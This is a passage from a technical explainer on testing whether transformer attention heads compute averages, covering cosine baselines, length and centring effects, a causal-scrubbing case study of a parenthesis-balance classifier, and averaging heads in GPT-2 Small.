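Since the sum of squares can't exceed 1, copying is the worst case, and no head reading these ten vectors could score below 0.954. Something similar is true of any text. If every value vector has a cosine of at least $t$ with the uniform average, and $t$ isn't negative, then so does every output the head could produce:

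$$o \cdot \hat o = \sum_i a_i\, u_i \cdot \hat o \;\ge\; t\,\lVert \hat o\rVert \sum_i a_i \lVert u_i\rVert \;\ge\; t\,\lVert \hat o\rVert\,\lVert o\rVert.$$

The last step, the triangle inequality, gives a minimum cosine that researchers can compute from the value vectors before looking at any attention weights. If the least typical value vector in a text has a cosine of 0.8 with the average, a head that scores 0.85 is only 0.05 above the minimum.

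### How much the vectors in real models share

For $n$ vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosines are all $r$, a head that copies one of them has a cosine of $\sqrt{r + (1-r)/n}$ with their average. In the example, $r$ is 0.9. With many tokens, this cosine approaches $\sqrt r$, so even a moderate pairwise cosine of 0.25 gives the copying head a cosine of about 0.5 with the average.

Pairwise cosines of that size are common inside language models. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped the internal vectors of Pythia-160m, a small language model, into clusters and compared the cluster centres. Their average pairwise cosine was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. A pairwise cosine of 0.362 would give a single centre a cosine of about 0.6 with the mean of many. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) measured the cosine with the mean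 directly for unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score each possible next token. The average was 0.518.

Researchers noticed this well before they began testing averaging claims. Adler and colleagues recount that Ethayarajh documented in 2019 that language models' vectors are spread very unevenly across the available directions. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one dimension accounted for about 76% of the expected cosine between two random tokens in GPT-2's final layer.

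None of these figures is for value vectors. Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, measured those in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, using 1,024 training texts of 2,048 tokens each. Value vectors from the same head and text were positively correlated on average. Tokens also gave themselves relatively high attention weights, and each head's weighted sum tended to have a high cosine with the current token's own value vector, increasingly so in later layers. Zhai concludes that attention spends much of its capacity on information the token already has. The proposed remedy removes from the weighted sum $z_n$ everything that lies along the current token's value vector $v_n$:

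$$z_n' = z_n - \frac{z_n \cdot v_n}{\lVert v_n\rVert^2}\, v_n.$$

Models trained with this change beat standard ones on average across eight benchmarks, by 0.26 percentage points at the smallest of three sizes and 1.36 at the largest.

A head can have a high cosine with the current token's value vector without mostly reading that token. In the example with ten vectors, a head that takes the uniform average has a cosine of 0.954 with every token's value vector, including the current one's. Applied to that average, Zhai's remedy shrinks the part that all the tokens share from 3 to 0.27, so some of the improvement could come from removing that part rather than the current token's own information.

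### Two measurements of attention outputs

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, provide a baseline for attention outputs themselves. They studied how Llama 2 7B reassembles words by taking words that are normally one token and splitting them in two, such as "po" and "or". In the second layer, attention carries information about the first piece to the position of the second. The attention outputs at that position had an average cosine of 0.948 across 6,254 pairs of words with the same first piece, and still 0.739 for words with different first pieces.

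| Second layer of Llama 2 7B | Same first piece | Different first pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention output | 0.948 | 0.739 |
| Head 24 | 0.923 | 0.214 |
| Head 27 | 0.998 | 0.144 |
| Head 28 | 0.834 | 0.231 |

Unrelated words have much lower cosines in the three heads in the table than in the full output, so a cosine of 0.7 would be unremarkable for the whole layer but substantial for head 27. Busigin and Pinter chose these heads because they carry most of the signal about the first piece. Heads that carry less of it could easily have higher baselines.

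Their interventions show that the common part can have little effect. When the model failed to reassemble a split word, they inserted the attention output from a successful split with the same second piece. This closed 53% of the gap between failure and success, measured by how closely the model's vector near the end of the network matched its vector for the intact word. Inserting the attention output of an unrelated word closed only 8%, although the baseline suggests that such a vector typically has a cosine of about 0.74 with the right one.

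That measure of success is itself a cosine, and Busigin and Pinter checked it against the model's predictions. Among the best fifth of splits, with an average cosine of 0.97, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time. Among the worst fifth, the average cosine was still 0.65, but the predictions matched only 24% of the time. A small cosine can also be informative. The three heads' outputs had an average cosine of 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word, yet their combined projection onto it had a rank correlation of 0.52 with success.

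Súkeník and colleagues tested how uniform attention affects the similarity between positions. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT2-XL, they replaced each head's attention weights with uniform ones, added the head's output to the residual stream, and measured the average cosine between token vectors in the same text. They scaled each head's output up to the size of the whole layer's, because a single head would otherwise barely change the sum. The average cosine was already positive at every layer. Applying the value and output matrices without mixing positions lowered it. The head's real attention brought it back to slightly above its starting value, and uniform attention raised it much further, though the gap between the two was fairly small in GPT2-XL.

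The similarity between a head's outputs doesn't always rise as attention becomes more even, because the head's matrices can counteract the mixing. Súkeník and colleagues derived one condition that guarantees a rise and another that guarantees a fall. About half of the heads met the first condition and few met the second. So in most heads, the real outputs differ more from one position to the next than uniform averages would.

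Uniform averages at nearby positions are similar even when the tokens have nothing in common. If the value vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, the averages of the first $m$ and the first $n$, with $m$ less than $n$, have a cosine of $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 0.990 for positions 50 and 51 and 0.913 for positions 50 and 60. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) argues that this similarity helps models with no explicit position signal to keep track of word order, because after the first layer neighbouring positions tend to be closer in angle than distant ones. In an averaging test, the average from a nearby wrong position in the same text can therefore have almost as high a cosine as the average from the correct one.

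Averaging some kinds of vectors can give a high cosine even for unrelated inputs. An early version of the analysis in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged each model's internal vectors over all the tokens in a text. In left-to-right models, the averages for nearly any two words, including random pairs, had a cosine of about 1.000, because one early token had a vector large enough to dominate the average. Averaging a head's value vectors usually avoids this problem.

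### What cosine loses by ignoring length

In the examples so far, the cosine is high although the head doesn't average. Attention sinks cause a different problem, as in the GPT-2 example, where the approximation has exactly the right direction but is too long. Suppose a head puts 70% of its weight on a sink whose value vector is zero and spreads the other 30% evenly over the remaining tokens. Its output is 0.3 times the average of those tokens, so the output and the average have a cosine of 1. But approximating the output by the average gives a relative error of $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.3$ and a centred variance explained of $1 - 0.49/0.09 \approx -4.4$.

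If the sink always takes 70% of the attention weight, multiplying the approximation by 0.3 corrects its length. But if the sink takes 70% at one position and 10% at another, the outputs are 0.3 and 0.9 times the average, and no single factor fits both, even though the cosine is 1 at both positions. This change in length might be the most important thing the head does. Moving weight on and off the sink scales the head's output up and down, and can reduce it to what *One Token Is Enough* calls an approximate "no-op".

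Averaging also changes length on its own. Take $n$ vectors of length 1 that are all at right angles. When we square the length of their average, the products between different vectors are zero, which leaves

$$\Big\lVert \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n e_i \Big\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^n \lVert e_i\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The average therefore has length $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.5 for four tokens and 0.1 for a hundred. Random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the rule holds approximately for them too. If the vectors instead have a pairwise cosine of $r$, the length is $\sqrt{r + (1-r)/n}$, which approaches $\sqrt r$ as $n$ grows.

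Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, showed that a model can get information about position in a text from this shrinkage. They started with an untrained transformer with random parameters and no positional embeddings, the vectors that normally mark each token's position. Its attention scores were all close to zero, so its attention was almost uniform. They proved that the variance of the attention output at position $m$ is then proportional to $1/m$. A small classifier trained on the model's vectors could estimate each token's position, even though the inputs were random vectors.

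Layer normalisation doesn't erase this signal, because it rescales the whole running sum. The token's own part stays the same size while the attention part shrinks, so the proportions still depend on position.

When Chi and colleagues trained a model without positional embeddings, its lowest layer still showed nearly the same decay, but higher layers departed from it. This suggests a simple check for individual heads, in which one can subtract the shared part and plot the length of the output against position on log-log axes. An even average over unrelated tokens gives a slope of −1/2. A head that copies one token, or averages the last five, gives a flat line after the first few positions. Real text will usually give a shallower slope than −1/2 because its tokens are related. Chi and colleagues pooled all the heads in a layer, so their result doesn't show which ones average.

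Length can also affect what later heads do. Farrell, in *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, studied a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The inputs were random tokens, except that one token, A, appeared three times, followed by B the first time and by C the second. When the second A was within about four tokens of the third, the model gave C a clearly higher probability than B. The second-layer induction head favoured recent tokens generally, a trend visible across 48 random tokens. The trend persisted after Farrell removed the positional embeddings and silenced all but one of the first-layer heads.

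Farrell's tentative explanation is that seven of the eight first-layer heads roughly average the random tokens they see. By the $1/\sqrt n$ rule, their outputs at position 50 are about a fifth as long as at position 2, and this difference affects the induction head's attention scores. The remaining head attends strongly to the current token, and its output shrinks much less. Farrell doubts that the bias helps the model. Rescaling the first-layer outputs to a constant length would test the explanation directly. If the recency bias disappeared, that would show that a change can leave every cosine at 1 and still alter where the next layer attends.

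The shrinkage may even be harmful. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) found that the variance of attention outputs falls as texts get longer in models with a single attention head. On texts longer than those in training, the rest of the model therefore receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. Normalising the attention output improved performance on longer texts but only partly corrected this mismatch.

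Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) already took length into account in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, by combining attention weights with the lengths of the vectors they multiply. They found that BERT, an older language model, takes little from the special tokens that earlier studies had considered important. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, compared the outputs of BERT's heads at different positions by their unnormalised dot products, which mix length and direction. In each text, most of a head's strongest pairs involved the same token. They interpret this as specialisation, but one unusually long output vector would produce the same pattern, since it has large dot products with many others. It is better to report the cosine and the ratio of lengths separately.

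### Which mean to subtract

Centring can greatly lower a cosine. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compared average embeddings from groups of AI agents at successive times. The cosine from one time to the next was about 0.96, but only 0.36 to 0.39 after subtracting the overall mean. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) instead added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons. Cosine's accuracy at matching neurons to the right concepts fell below 5%, while the other metrics were unaffected. That study recommends Pearson correlation, which is cosine after centring.

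For a head there are several means to choose from. The first-layer head in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* shows why the choice matters. In that model, the value vector after the output matrix for token $k$ at position $i$ is almost exactly a sum,

$$u_{k,i} \approx b + a_k + p_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $a_k$ depends only on the token and $p_i$ only on the position. Interactions between token and position account for less than 0.002% of the centred variance. So besides the displacement, the head's output at step $n$ contains $b$ and the average of the first $n$ position parts. Subtracting one overall mean removes $b$ but leaves most of the position term, which is the same for every walk at that step. An approximation can therefore score well without using the moves at all. Subtracting a separate mean for each position, computed from other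 texts, removes both terms.

The score also depends on which mean is subtracted from the real outputs and the approximations. If each set has its own mean subtracted, constant errors don't affect the score, just as they don't affect centred variance explained. Subtracting the real outputs' mean from both keeps those errors in the score, which is appropriate when the claim covers the whole output.

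Neither method deals with a component that all the tokens in one text share, such as a direction for Spanish. Subtracting the text's own mean value vector would remove it, but that vector is the uniform average, so nothing would be left to test. One solution is to compare the error with the error of a head that copies a token at random:

$$R = \frac{\lVert o - \hat o\rVert^2}{\frac1n \sum_i \lVert u_i - \hat o\rVert^2}.$$

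Anything all the tokens share cancels, because both sets of weights sum to one. In the example with ten vectors, $R$ is 1 for the copying head, 0.11 for a head that averages five tokens, and 0 for one that weights all ten equally.

A few dimensions with very high variance can dominate a centred score too. Adler and colleagues found that 40% of the variation in GPT-2's vectors at the input to the first layer depends on which token is present. After they rescaled each dimension to the same variance, the share rose to 90%. At one of the lower layers of Gemma 2, rescaling lowered the share from 52% to 32%. Since rescaling can raise or lower the share, it makes sense to report the score with and without it.

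### Reference points for a centred cosine

Centred cosines still need to be compared with those from alternative predictions. Adler and colleagues predicted how the average vector for each of 1,000 common tokens changes from layer to layer, using each head's average attention from one type of token to another. They then repeated the prediction with deliberately worse versions of the attention.

| Attention used in the prediction | GPT-2 Small: centred cosine | GPT-2 Small: relative error | Gemma 2: centred cosine |
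|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average for each pair of token types | 0.907 | 0.434 | 0.830 |
| None: each token runs through the model alone | 0.797 | 0.643 | 0.686 |
| Spread evenly over token types | 0.776 | 0.630 | 0.666 |
| Measured averages assigned to the wrong tokens | 0.672 | 0.754 | 0.616 |

So a centred cosine of 0.78 in GPT-2 would be no evidence for any particular account of attention, because one can do slightly better by ignoring the context entirely. All the versions begin with the token's own embedding, which accounts for much of the final vector. (These are residual-stream vectors. A head's output doesn't include the embedding, so its baselines have to be measured separately.)

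Adler and colleagues also report that the predicted length of the attention layers' average outputs was between 0.91 and 1.24 times the real length, depending on the model. But they measure how far individual heads depart from their mean fields with the uncentred cosine, which makes a head that always writes the same large vector look more predictable than the varying part of its output is. In the two larger Pythia models they tested, this measure of departure peaked midway through training and then fell, even though substituting the mean field degraded performance more and more.

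A reported cosine also needs an upper reference point, because two estimates of the same vector from different data won't agree perfectly. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) calculates this for difference-of-means directions. If there are $n$ examples per class in $d$ dimensions, and the class means are $\rho$ standard deviations apart, two independent runs have an expected cosine of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

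For the study's measurements on a small Qwen model, with 256 examples per class and 1,536 dimensions, this is about 0.98 to 0.99. A cosine of 0.98 between a probe direction fitted to head outputs and one fitted to approximations could therefore be as good as a perfect match. A uniform average has no parameters to estimate, so its own ceiling is 1. For a fixed weighted average, one can estimate the weights twice from separate sets of texts and measure how well the two approximations agree.

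## A head that measures the share of open parentheses

Claims that a head computes an average are easier to test in a model small enough for researchers to work out what nearly every part does. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, includes an early and unusually thorough example, using a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The string `(())()` is balanced because each opening parenthesis pairs with a closing one after it, while `())(` is not. One of the model's heads takes a nearly even average over part of the string, and later layers use that average to reach the answer. The team derived a formula for the head's output and tested it by replacement. They did not use probes, and the cosines they report compare value vectors with each other, not the formula with the head's real output.

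The model has three layers with two heads each. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 0.0 is the first head in the first layer. Each string has up to 40 parentheses between a start token at position 0 and an end token, and the model gives its answer at the start token. The model has no causal mask, so every position can attend to both earlier and later positions. About 92% of the 100,000 training strings were random strings of even length, and the rest were special cases and strings that other models had misclassified. The test strings were all random, and 26% were balanced. The model classifies 99.99% of them correctly, with a loss of 0.0003.

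### From a running count to a proportion

A person would probably check a string by keeping a running count of unclosed parentheses. The team's account of the model is similar, except that the model works from right to left and uses proportions. Let $p_i$ be the share of opening parentheses among all the parentheses from position $i$ to the end. A string is balanced if it passes two tests:

- **The count test:** $p_1 = \tfrac12$, so the whole string has as many opening parentheses as closing ones.
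- **The horizon test:** $p_i \le \tfrac12$ at every position, so no opening parenthesis lacks a later partner.

Head 0.0 computes the share of open parentheses at each position. The MLPs in the first two layers turn it into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then carry the result of the count test from position 1 to the start token, while head 2.1 checks every position for a failure of the horizon test.

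The string `())(()` shows why the model needs both tests:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| $p_i$ | 3/6 | 2/5 | 2/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $2p_i - 1$ | 0 | −1/5 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

It has three opening and three closing parentheses, so it passes the count test. But from position 4 onward it has two opening parentheses and one closing one, so it fails the horizon test.

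In the first layer, an attention score can depend only on the two tokens involved and their positions. When the current token is an opening parenthesis, head 0.0 gives another position the same score whether it holds an opening or a closing parenthesis. The attention weights then depend only on position and string length, so the head computes a fixed weighted average. The weights are roughly even over the current and later positions and roughly zero over earlier ones.

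It doesn't matter much if the head is less regular at closing parentheses. As we read from right to left, the share of open parentheses can rise above one half only at an opening parenthesis, so every string that fails the horizon test fails it at at least one opening parenthesis. A string that begins with a closing parenthesis is unbalanced no matter how many of each kind it contains.

The value vectors are simple too. After the output matrix, those for `(` point almost the same way at every position, with a cosine of at least 0.994 with their mean, $h_{\text{open}}$. Those for `)` have a cosine of at least 0.995 with theirs, $h_{\text{close}}$. The two means point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.995. If the weights are even and a share $p$ of the positions hold opening parentheses, the head output is

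$$o \approx p\,h_{\text{open}} + (1-p)\,h_{\text{close}} = \frac{h_{\text{open}} + h_{\text{close}}}{2} + (2p-1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}}}{2}.$$

The first term is small if the two means nearly cancel. Dropping it leaves the team's approximation,

$$\phi(p) = (2p-1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}}}{2}.$$

In the example, $\phi$ is zero at position 1, and at position 4 it is one third of the output for a string of only opening parentheses.

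The size of the dropped term depends on the lengths of the two means, but the cosine does not depend on those lengths. If the means are equally long, the dropped term is 5% as long as each of them. If $h_{\text{close}}$ is half as long as $h_{\text{open}}$, the dropped term is about 25% as long as $h_{\text{open}}$. Even 5% is comparable to the signals the model has to detect, because a string with 21 opening and 19 closing parentheses gives $2p_1 - 1 = 0.05$. But the dropped term is the same for every string, so later layers can allow for it with a fixed threshold.

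Cosine similarity would be a poor test of $\phi$ because both the sign and length of this head's output matter, and cosine ignores length. All the head's outputs lie close to a single line, so the cosine between almost any two of them is near 1 or −1. At position 4, a head that copied the current token would output $h_{\text{open}}$, which has a cosine of about 1 with $\phi$ but is three times as long. At position 1 of a balanced string, $\phi$ is the zero vector, so its cosine with the real output is undefined.

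### How causal scrubbing works

Causal scrubbing is a replacement test that takes its replacements from the model's own activity on other inputs. In outline:

1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram showing which components matter, which feature of the input each one computes, and where it gets its information.
2. Choose a string at random. Its correct label is the target for scoring.
3. Working backwards from the model's output, take each component in the diagram and choose a random string that matches the original on that component's feature. Use the component's output from the new string, and repeat the procedure for whatever feeds into it.
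4. Run everything that the hypothesis treats as unimportant on random strings.
5. Repeat this many times and compare the average loss with that of the untouched model.

Suppose the original string is balanced, and we hypothesize that head 2.0 performs the count test and head 2.1 the horizon test. We could take head 2.0's output from `())(()`, which passes the count test, and head 2.1's output from `()))`, which passes the horizon test. Neither string is balanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the model should still output "balanced".

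The team scored the result with a measure they call the loss recovered. A score of 100% means the loss matches the untouched model's, and 0% means it matches the loss after randomly shuffling the labels, 4.30. Replacement tests usually use the same 100% point but set 0% at the loss after removing a component.

Redwood Research prefers this kind of resampling to inserting zeros or means, which can give the model vectors that don't normally occur in it. Head 0.0 illustrates another problem with zeros and means. If the strings contain equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses on average, the head's mean output at position 1 is close to $\phi(\tfrac12)$, which is close to zero. Inserting either the mean or zeros would therefore signal to later layers that every string passes the count test. Outputs from random strings also carry no information about the original string, but they vary as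 much as real outputs do.

To test $\phi$, the team wrote the head's output as $\phi(p)$ plus a remainder and treated only $\phi(p)$ as important, so the remainder could come from any string. Every remainder contains the constant term that $\phi$ drops, which makes the test insensitive to that term.

### How much of the score is due to the average

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
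|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 do the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first token is `(` | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Same, and they get the count from head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Same, and head 0.0 writes it as $\phi(p)$ | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Head 2.1 does the horizon test position by position, with even weights | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
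| Same, with adjusted weights | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Count through $\phi(p)$ and horizon with adjusted weights, combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess of 26% balanced | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

(The team's table does not include the constant guess. Its figures follow from the share of balanced strings.)

The hypothesis that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count from head 0.0 recovered 88% of the loss, and adding $\phi$ left the score unchanged. These results are weaker evidence for the average than they seem, because most of the score comes from parts of the model that aren't being tested, especially head 2.1, which still receives strings that match the original on the horizon test. When the team gave head 0.0 a random string in its paths to heads 1.0 and 2.0, the score fell only to 84%.

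A narrower scale gives a better idea of how much $\phi$ explains. A score of 84% corresponds to a loss of about 0.69. The loss was 0.30 with no restriction on where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information. With $\phi$ it was 0.53, about 40% of the way from 0.69 to 0.30. So the average matters, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 seem to use other information as well. The team had some evidence that head 1.1 supplies some of it by detecting certain failures of the horizon test and copying that information to position 1.

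The swaps also had to preserve only whether the string passed the count test and began with an opening parenthesis, not the share itself. Before the team added $\phi$, a head that wrote one vector for equal counts and another for unequal counts could have scored just as well as one that measured the share. Causal scrubbing encourages yes-or-no features because it allows a swap only when two strings match exactly on the feature. It cannot swap a string with a share of 0.48 for one with a share of 0.50, even though the shares are close.

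Adding $\phi$ tests how the head encodes the share. As the team points out, it does not provide further evidence that the head measures the right share, since measuring the wrong one would already have lowered the earlier score. The evidence for even weights comes mainly from the attention pattern.

### Correcting the even weights

The pattern is not quite even. Head 0.0 also gives some weight to positions before the current one, spread fairly evenly among them. Let $b$ be the total weight on those earlier positions. The adjusted share is then

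$$p_{\text{adj}} = b\,p_{\text{before}} + (1-b)\,p_{\text{after}},$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ is the share of opening parentheses before the current position and $p_{\text{after}}$ is the share from the current position onward, which is the original $p_i$. The team estimated $b$ from the attention pattern for each position and string length, and used the same values for every string. The adjusted share is thus still a fixed weighted average, but no longer an even one over a subset.

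In `((()`, for example, the last two tokens are an opening and a closing parenthesis, so the original share at position 3 is exactly 1/2 and passes the horizon test. The two earlier tokens are both opening parentheses, so any weight on them raises the adjusted share above 1/2. With $b = 0.2$, the adjusted share is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times \tfrac12 = 0.6$.

Strings like this one explain the low score of 77% for the position-by-position horizon test. The procedure chose a separate string for each of head 2.1's input positions. A string that passed at one position by the original measure could still give head 2.1 an input that signals a failure, and one such signal is enough to make the model output "unbalanced". If each replacement had a 2% chance of causing a false alarm, 40 replacements would cause at least one false alarm 55% of the time. With even weights, the average loss on balanced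 strings was 3.61. Using the adjusted share excluded many of the misleading replacements and raised the overall score to 84%, mostly by improving results on balanced strings.

The algorithm still works with this adjustment. For a string of length $n$, the share over the whole string, $p_1$, gives the tokens before position $q$ a combined weight of $(q-1)/n$. Head 0.0 always gives them less weight, so its average depends more on the later tokens than $p_1$ does. If the string passes the count test, $p_1$ is 1/2, and the adjusted share exceeds 1/2 exactly when $p_{\text{after}}$ does. At position 4 of `())(()`, the earlier share is 1/3 and the later share is 2/3. With $b = 0.2$, the adjusted share is 0.6, which is above 1/2, so the string still fails.

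The two measures can disagree on strings that fail the count test, such as `)))(`. At the last position, the original share is 1, but with $b = 0.6$ the adjusted share is 0.4. Head 2.1 likewise does not clearly flag many strings that end in `(` and have far more closing than opening parentheses. The model still classifies them correctly because head 2.0 detects the unequal count.

A rise from 77% to 84% is not decisive on its own, because the team got the same increase by a method they considered illegitimate. They kept the even weights but split the input to head 2.1 at each position into parts and took each part from a different string. That makes the hypothesis more specific, so the score should fall or stay the same if the parts work as claimed. Instead it rose, apparently because mixing parts from several strings diluted the false alarms. The team suggests letting an adversary require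 that the parts come from the same string whenever the hypothesis allows it. The case for the adjusted weights is stronger because the attention pattern is independent evidence for them.

### Worse than a constant guess

When the team combined the hypotheses about the count and the horizon, each run used up to 51 different strings, and the loss was 1.22. This is roughly the sum of the losses for the two separate hypotheses, 0.53 and 0.68. A score of 72% sounds respectable, but always predicting a 26% chance that the string is balanced would give a much lower loss:

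$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573.$$

On the team's scale, that constant guess recovers 87%, about the same as the hypothesis with $\phi$. The percentages look high because the scale's zero point is set at very poor performance. The model is extremely confident, so shuffling the labels makes it confidently wrong on 39% of strings.

The team raised this objection themselves in a comment and acknowledged that they should have included the comparison. They replied that causal scrubbing preserves the model's confidence, so each mistake incurs a large penalty. They expected the scrubbed model to do much better than the constant guess if one first recalibrated its probabilities. Another researcher accepted the principle but thought that results worse than a constant guess would need very extensive justification before anyone else should care about them.

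The accuracy figures partly support the team's reply. The combined hypothesis is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". If its correct answers add no loss, its wrong ones add an average of $1.22/0.18 \approx 6.8$ nats each, which corresponds to giving the true answer a probability of about 0.1%. Giving the same answers with a constant probability of 82% would reduce the loss to 0.47, somewhat below 0.573. Recalibration could do better by using the differences in confidence between strings, but the team did not report trying it.

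The combined hypothesis therefore retains some information about the model's decisions but misses much of the detail. Comparing hypotheses is more informative than looking at any single score, as the team also concluded. The fall from 88% to 84% when head 0.0 receives a random string is evidence that the head's output matters, but the 88% alone is not.

### A wrong feature can score well

The first hypothesis in the table recovered 88% of the loss even though it was wrong about heads 1.0 and 2.0. Both heads also respond to whether the first token is an opening parenthesis. For example, `)(()` has as many opening as closing parentheses, yet head 2.0 treats it as unbalanced. Adding this check to the hypothesis raised the recovered loss to 93% and cut the loss on balanced strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The team notes that someone who had seen only the 88% result would have had little reason to look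 for a mistake.

Redwood Research warns that this is a general limitation of causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the method cannot show which one a component computes, because both permit the same swaps. If they usually occur together, a hypothesis that names the wrong feature may score almost as well as one that names the right feature.

Averages are especially prone to this problem because different averages of the same tokens tend to agree. In a string of 40 independent random parentheses, the share of opening parentheses in the whole string and the share in the last 30 have a correlation of $\sqrt{30/40} \approx 0.87$. In a test on random strings, a head that ignores the first ten tokens could easily be mistaken for one that averages over all 40. A better test would include strings on which the two shares differ clearly, such as ten opening parentheses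 followed by a balanced string of 30.

The same study applied causal scrubbing to induction heads in a two-layer language model, where a simple account recovered 35% of the loss and a more elaborate one recovered 86%. In one refinement, which resembled the test of $\phi$, the team approximated three first-layer heads as if each attended only to the current token, and treated the rest of their output as unimportant. One of the study's authors later described its core contribution as negative results about interpretability, and wrote that these results led the team to give up such work a few months later.

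### The same even attention for different algorithms

Identifying a head's attention pattern is only part of the work, because many patterns can solve the same task. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* for a related task with several types of bracket. Their models read from left to right and predict the next bracket, rather than classifying finished strings, so they must track which bracket to close next. After `[()(`, for example, the only valid closing bracket is `)`, because the last unclosed bracket is `(`.

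The proof concerns two-layer transformers in which the first layer supplies each bracket's type and nesting depth. For the model to work on strings of any length, the contributions of a matching pair to the second layer's attention output must cancel. Otherwise, inserting enough matched pairs would swamp the information about the unclosed brackets, although matched pairs should not affect what comes next. Wen and colleagues expressed this requirement as a condition on the attention scores and showed that, given suitable value vectors and a large enough MLP, the condition is sufficient as well as necessary.

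Uniform attention meets the condition. In `[()(`, the matched pair `()` cancels, leaving the contributions of `[` at depth one and `(` at depth two. Averaging divides these by the number of tokens, but layer normalisation restores the scale, and an MLP can then read off the last unclosed bracket. The model needs a start token because a string and the same string written twice have identical averages. (The parenthesis classifier can ignore this, since repeating a string doesn't change whether it is balanced.)

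In experiments, models with attention fixed to be uniform learned the task with over 99% accuracy. When the attention could vary, two-layer models with one head each reached at least 97%, but their attention patterns differed greatly between random initialisations. On one test string, the average squared difference between the second-layer patterns of two trained models was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to provide only type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so the variation depends a good deal on what the first layer is free to learn.

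An even attention pattern can therefore support quite different computations, depending on the value vectors and the later layers. The average contains only the share of opening parentheses in the parenthesis classifier, but it contains the whole list of unclosed brackets in the construction with several bracket types. The results also mean that another classifier trained on the same parentheses might not have a head like 0.0, since Redwood Research tested its account on one trained model.

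Testing models on longer strings can reveal differences that ordinary accuracy doesn't show. Wen and colleagues trained models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets and tested them on strings of 400 to 500. Among models whose first layer supplied only each bracket's type and depth, those in which matching pairs cancelled less well tended to be less accurate on the long strings. Adding a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved their accuracy.

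### An average that fails on long lists

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used an averaging account to predict a model's mistakes. They trained models on Python code with most parameters forced to zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to trace. One task was to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it was nested. In the model they examined, one head had queries close to zero and constant keys, so its attention weights were almost even. One coordinate of its value vectors was active at each opening bracket. The head averaged this coordinate over the text, and a later head closed the list with two brackets only if the average was high enough.

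This average is less robust than $\phi(p)$. In the parenthesis classifier, closing parentheses contribute with the opposite sign, so $\phi$ changes sign at a share of one half whatever the length of the string. The head in the code model averages only the opening brackets, so the same number of brackets gives a smaller result in a longer text. Two opening brackets give 0.1 in 20 tokens but 0.025 in 80 tokens, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket in 20 tokens. A long nested list can therefore have a lower average than a short flat one.

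Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly. Its errors tracked the decline in the activation that carried the average. They also made it wrongly close a flat list with two brackets by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists.

These predictions usefully supplement replacement tests because they concern texts chosen to separate the average from a correct count of nesting depth. The extra brackets are the more specific test, since a model could fail on long lists for many other reasons. To test the circuit as a whole, Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average over the training data and checked that the model still performed the task. They consider this check imperfect and write that full confidence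 would ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing.

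## First-layer heads in GPT-2 Small that summarise about fifty preceding tokens

Averaging heads also occur in models trained on ordinary text, where the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens rather than two parentheses. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) studied the twelve first-layer heads of GPT-2 Small. Six of them (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) spread their attention over roughly the last fifty tokens, and this spread depends only modestly on what those tokens are. Gibson argues that the six heads together give the MLP a linear summary of the recent text. One can use that summary to work out which MLP neurons respond to, for example, British spelling or astronomy.

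In this version of the claim, the softmax denominator is nearly constant, so each token's weight depends on its position and identity but hardly on the other tokens. The claim is easiest to test in the first layer, because attention scores there depend only on the two tokens involved and their positions.

### Splitting attention into position and content

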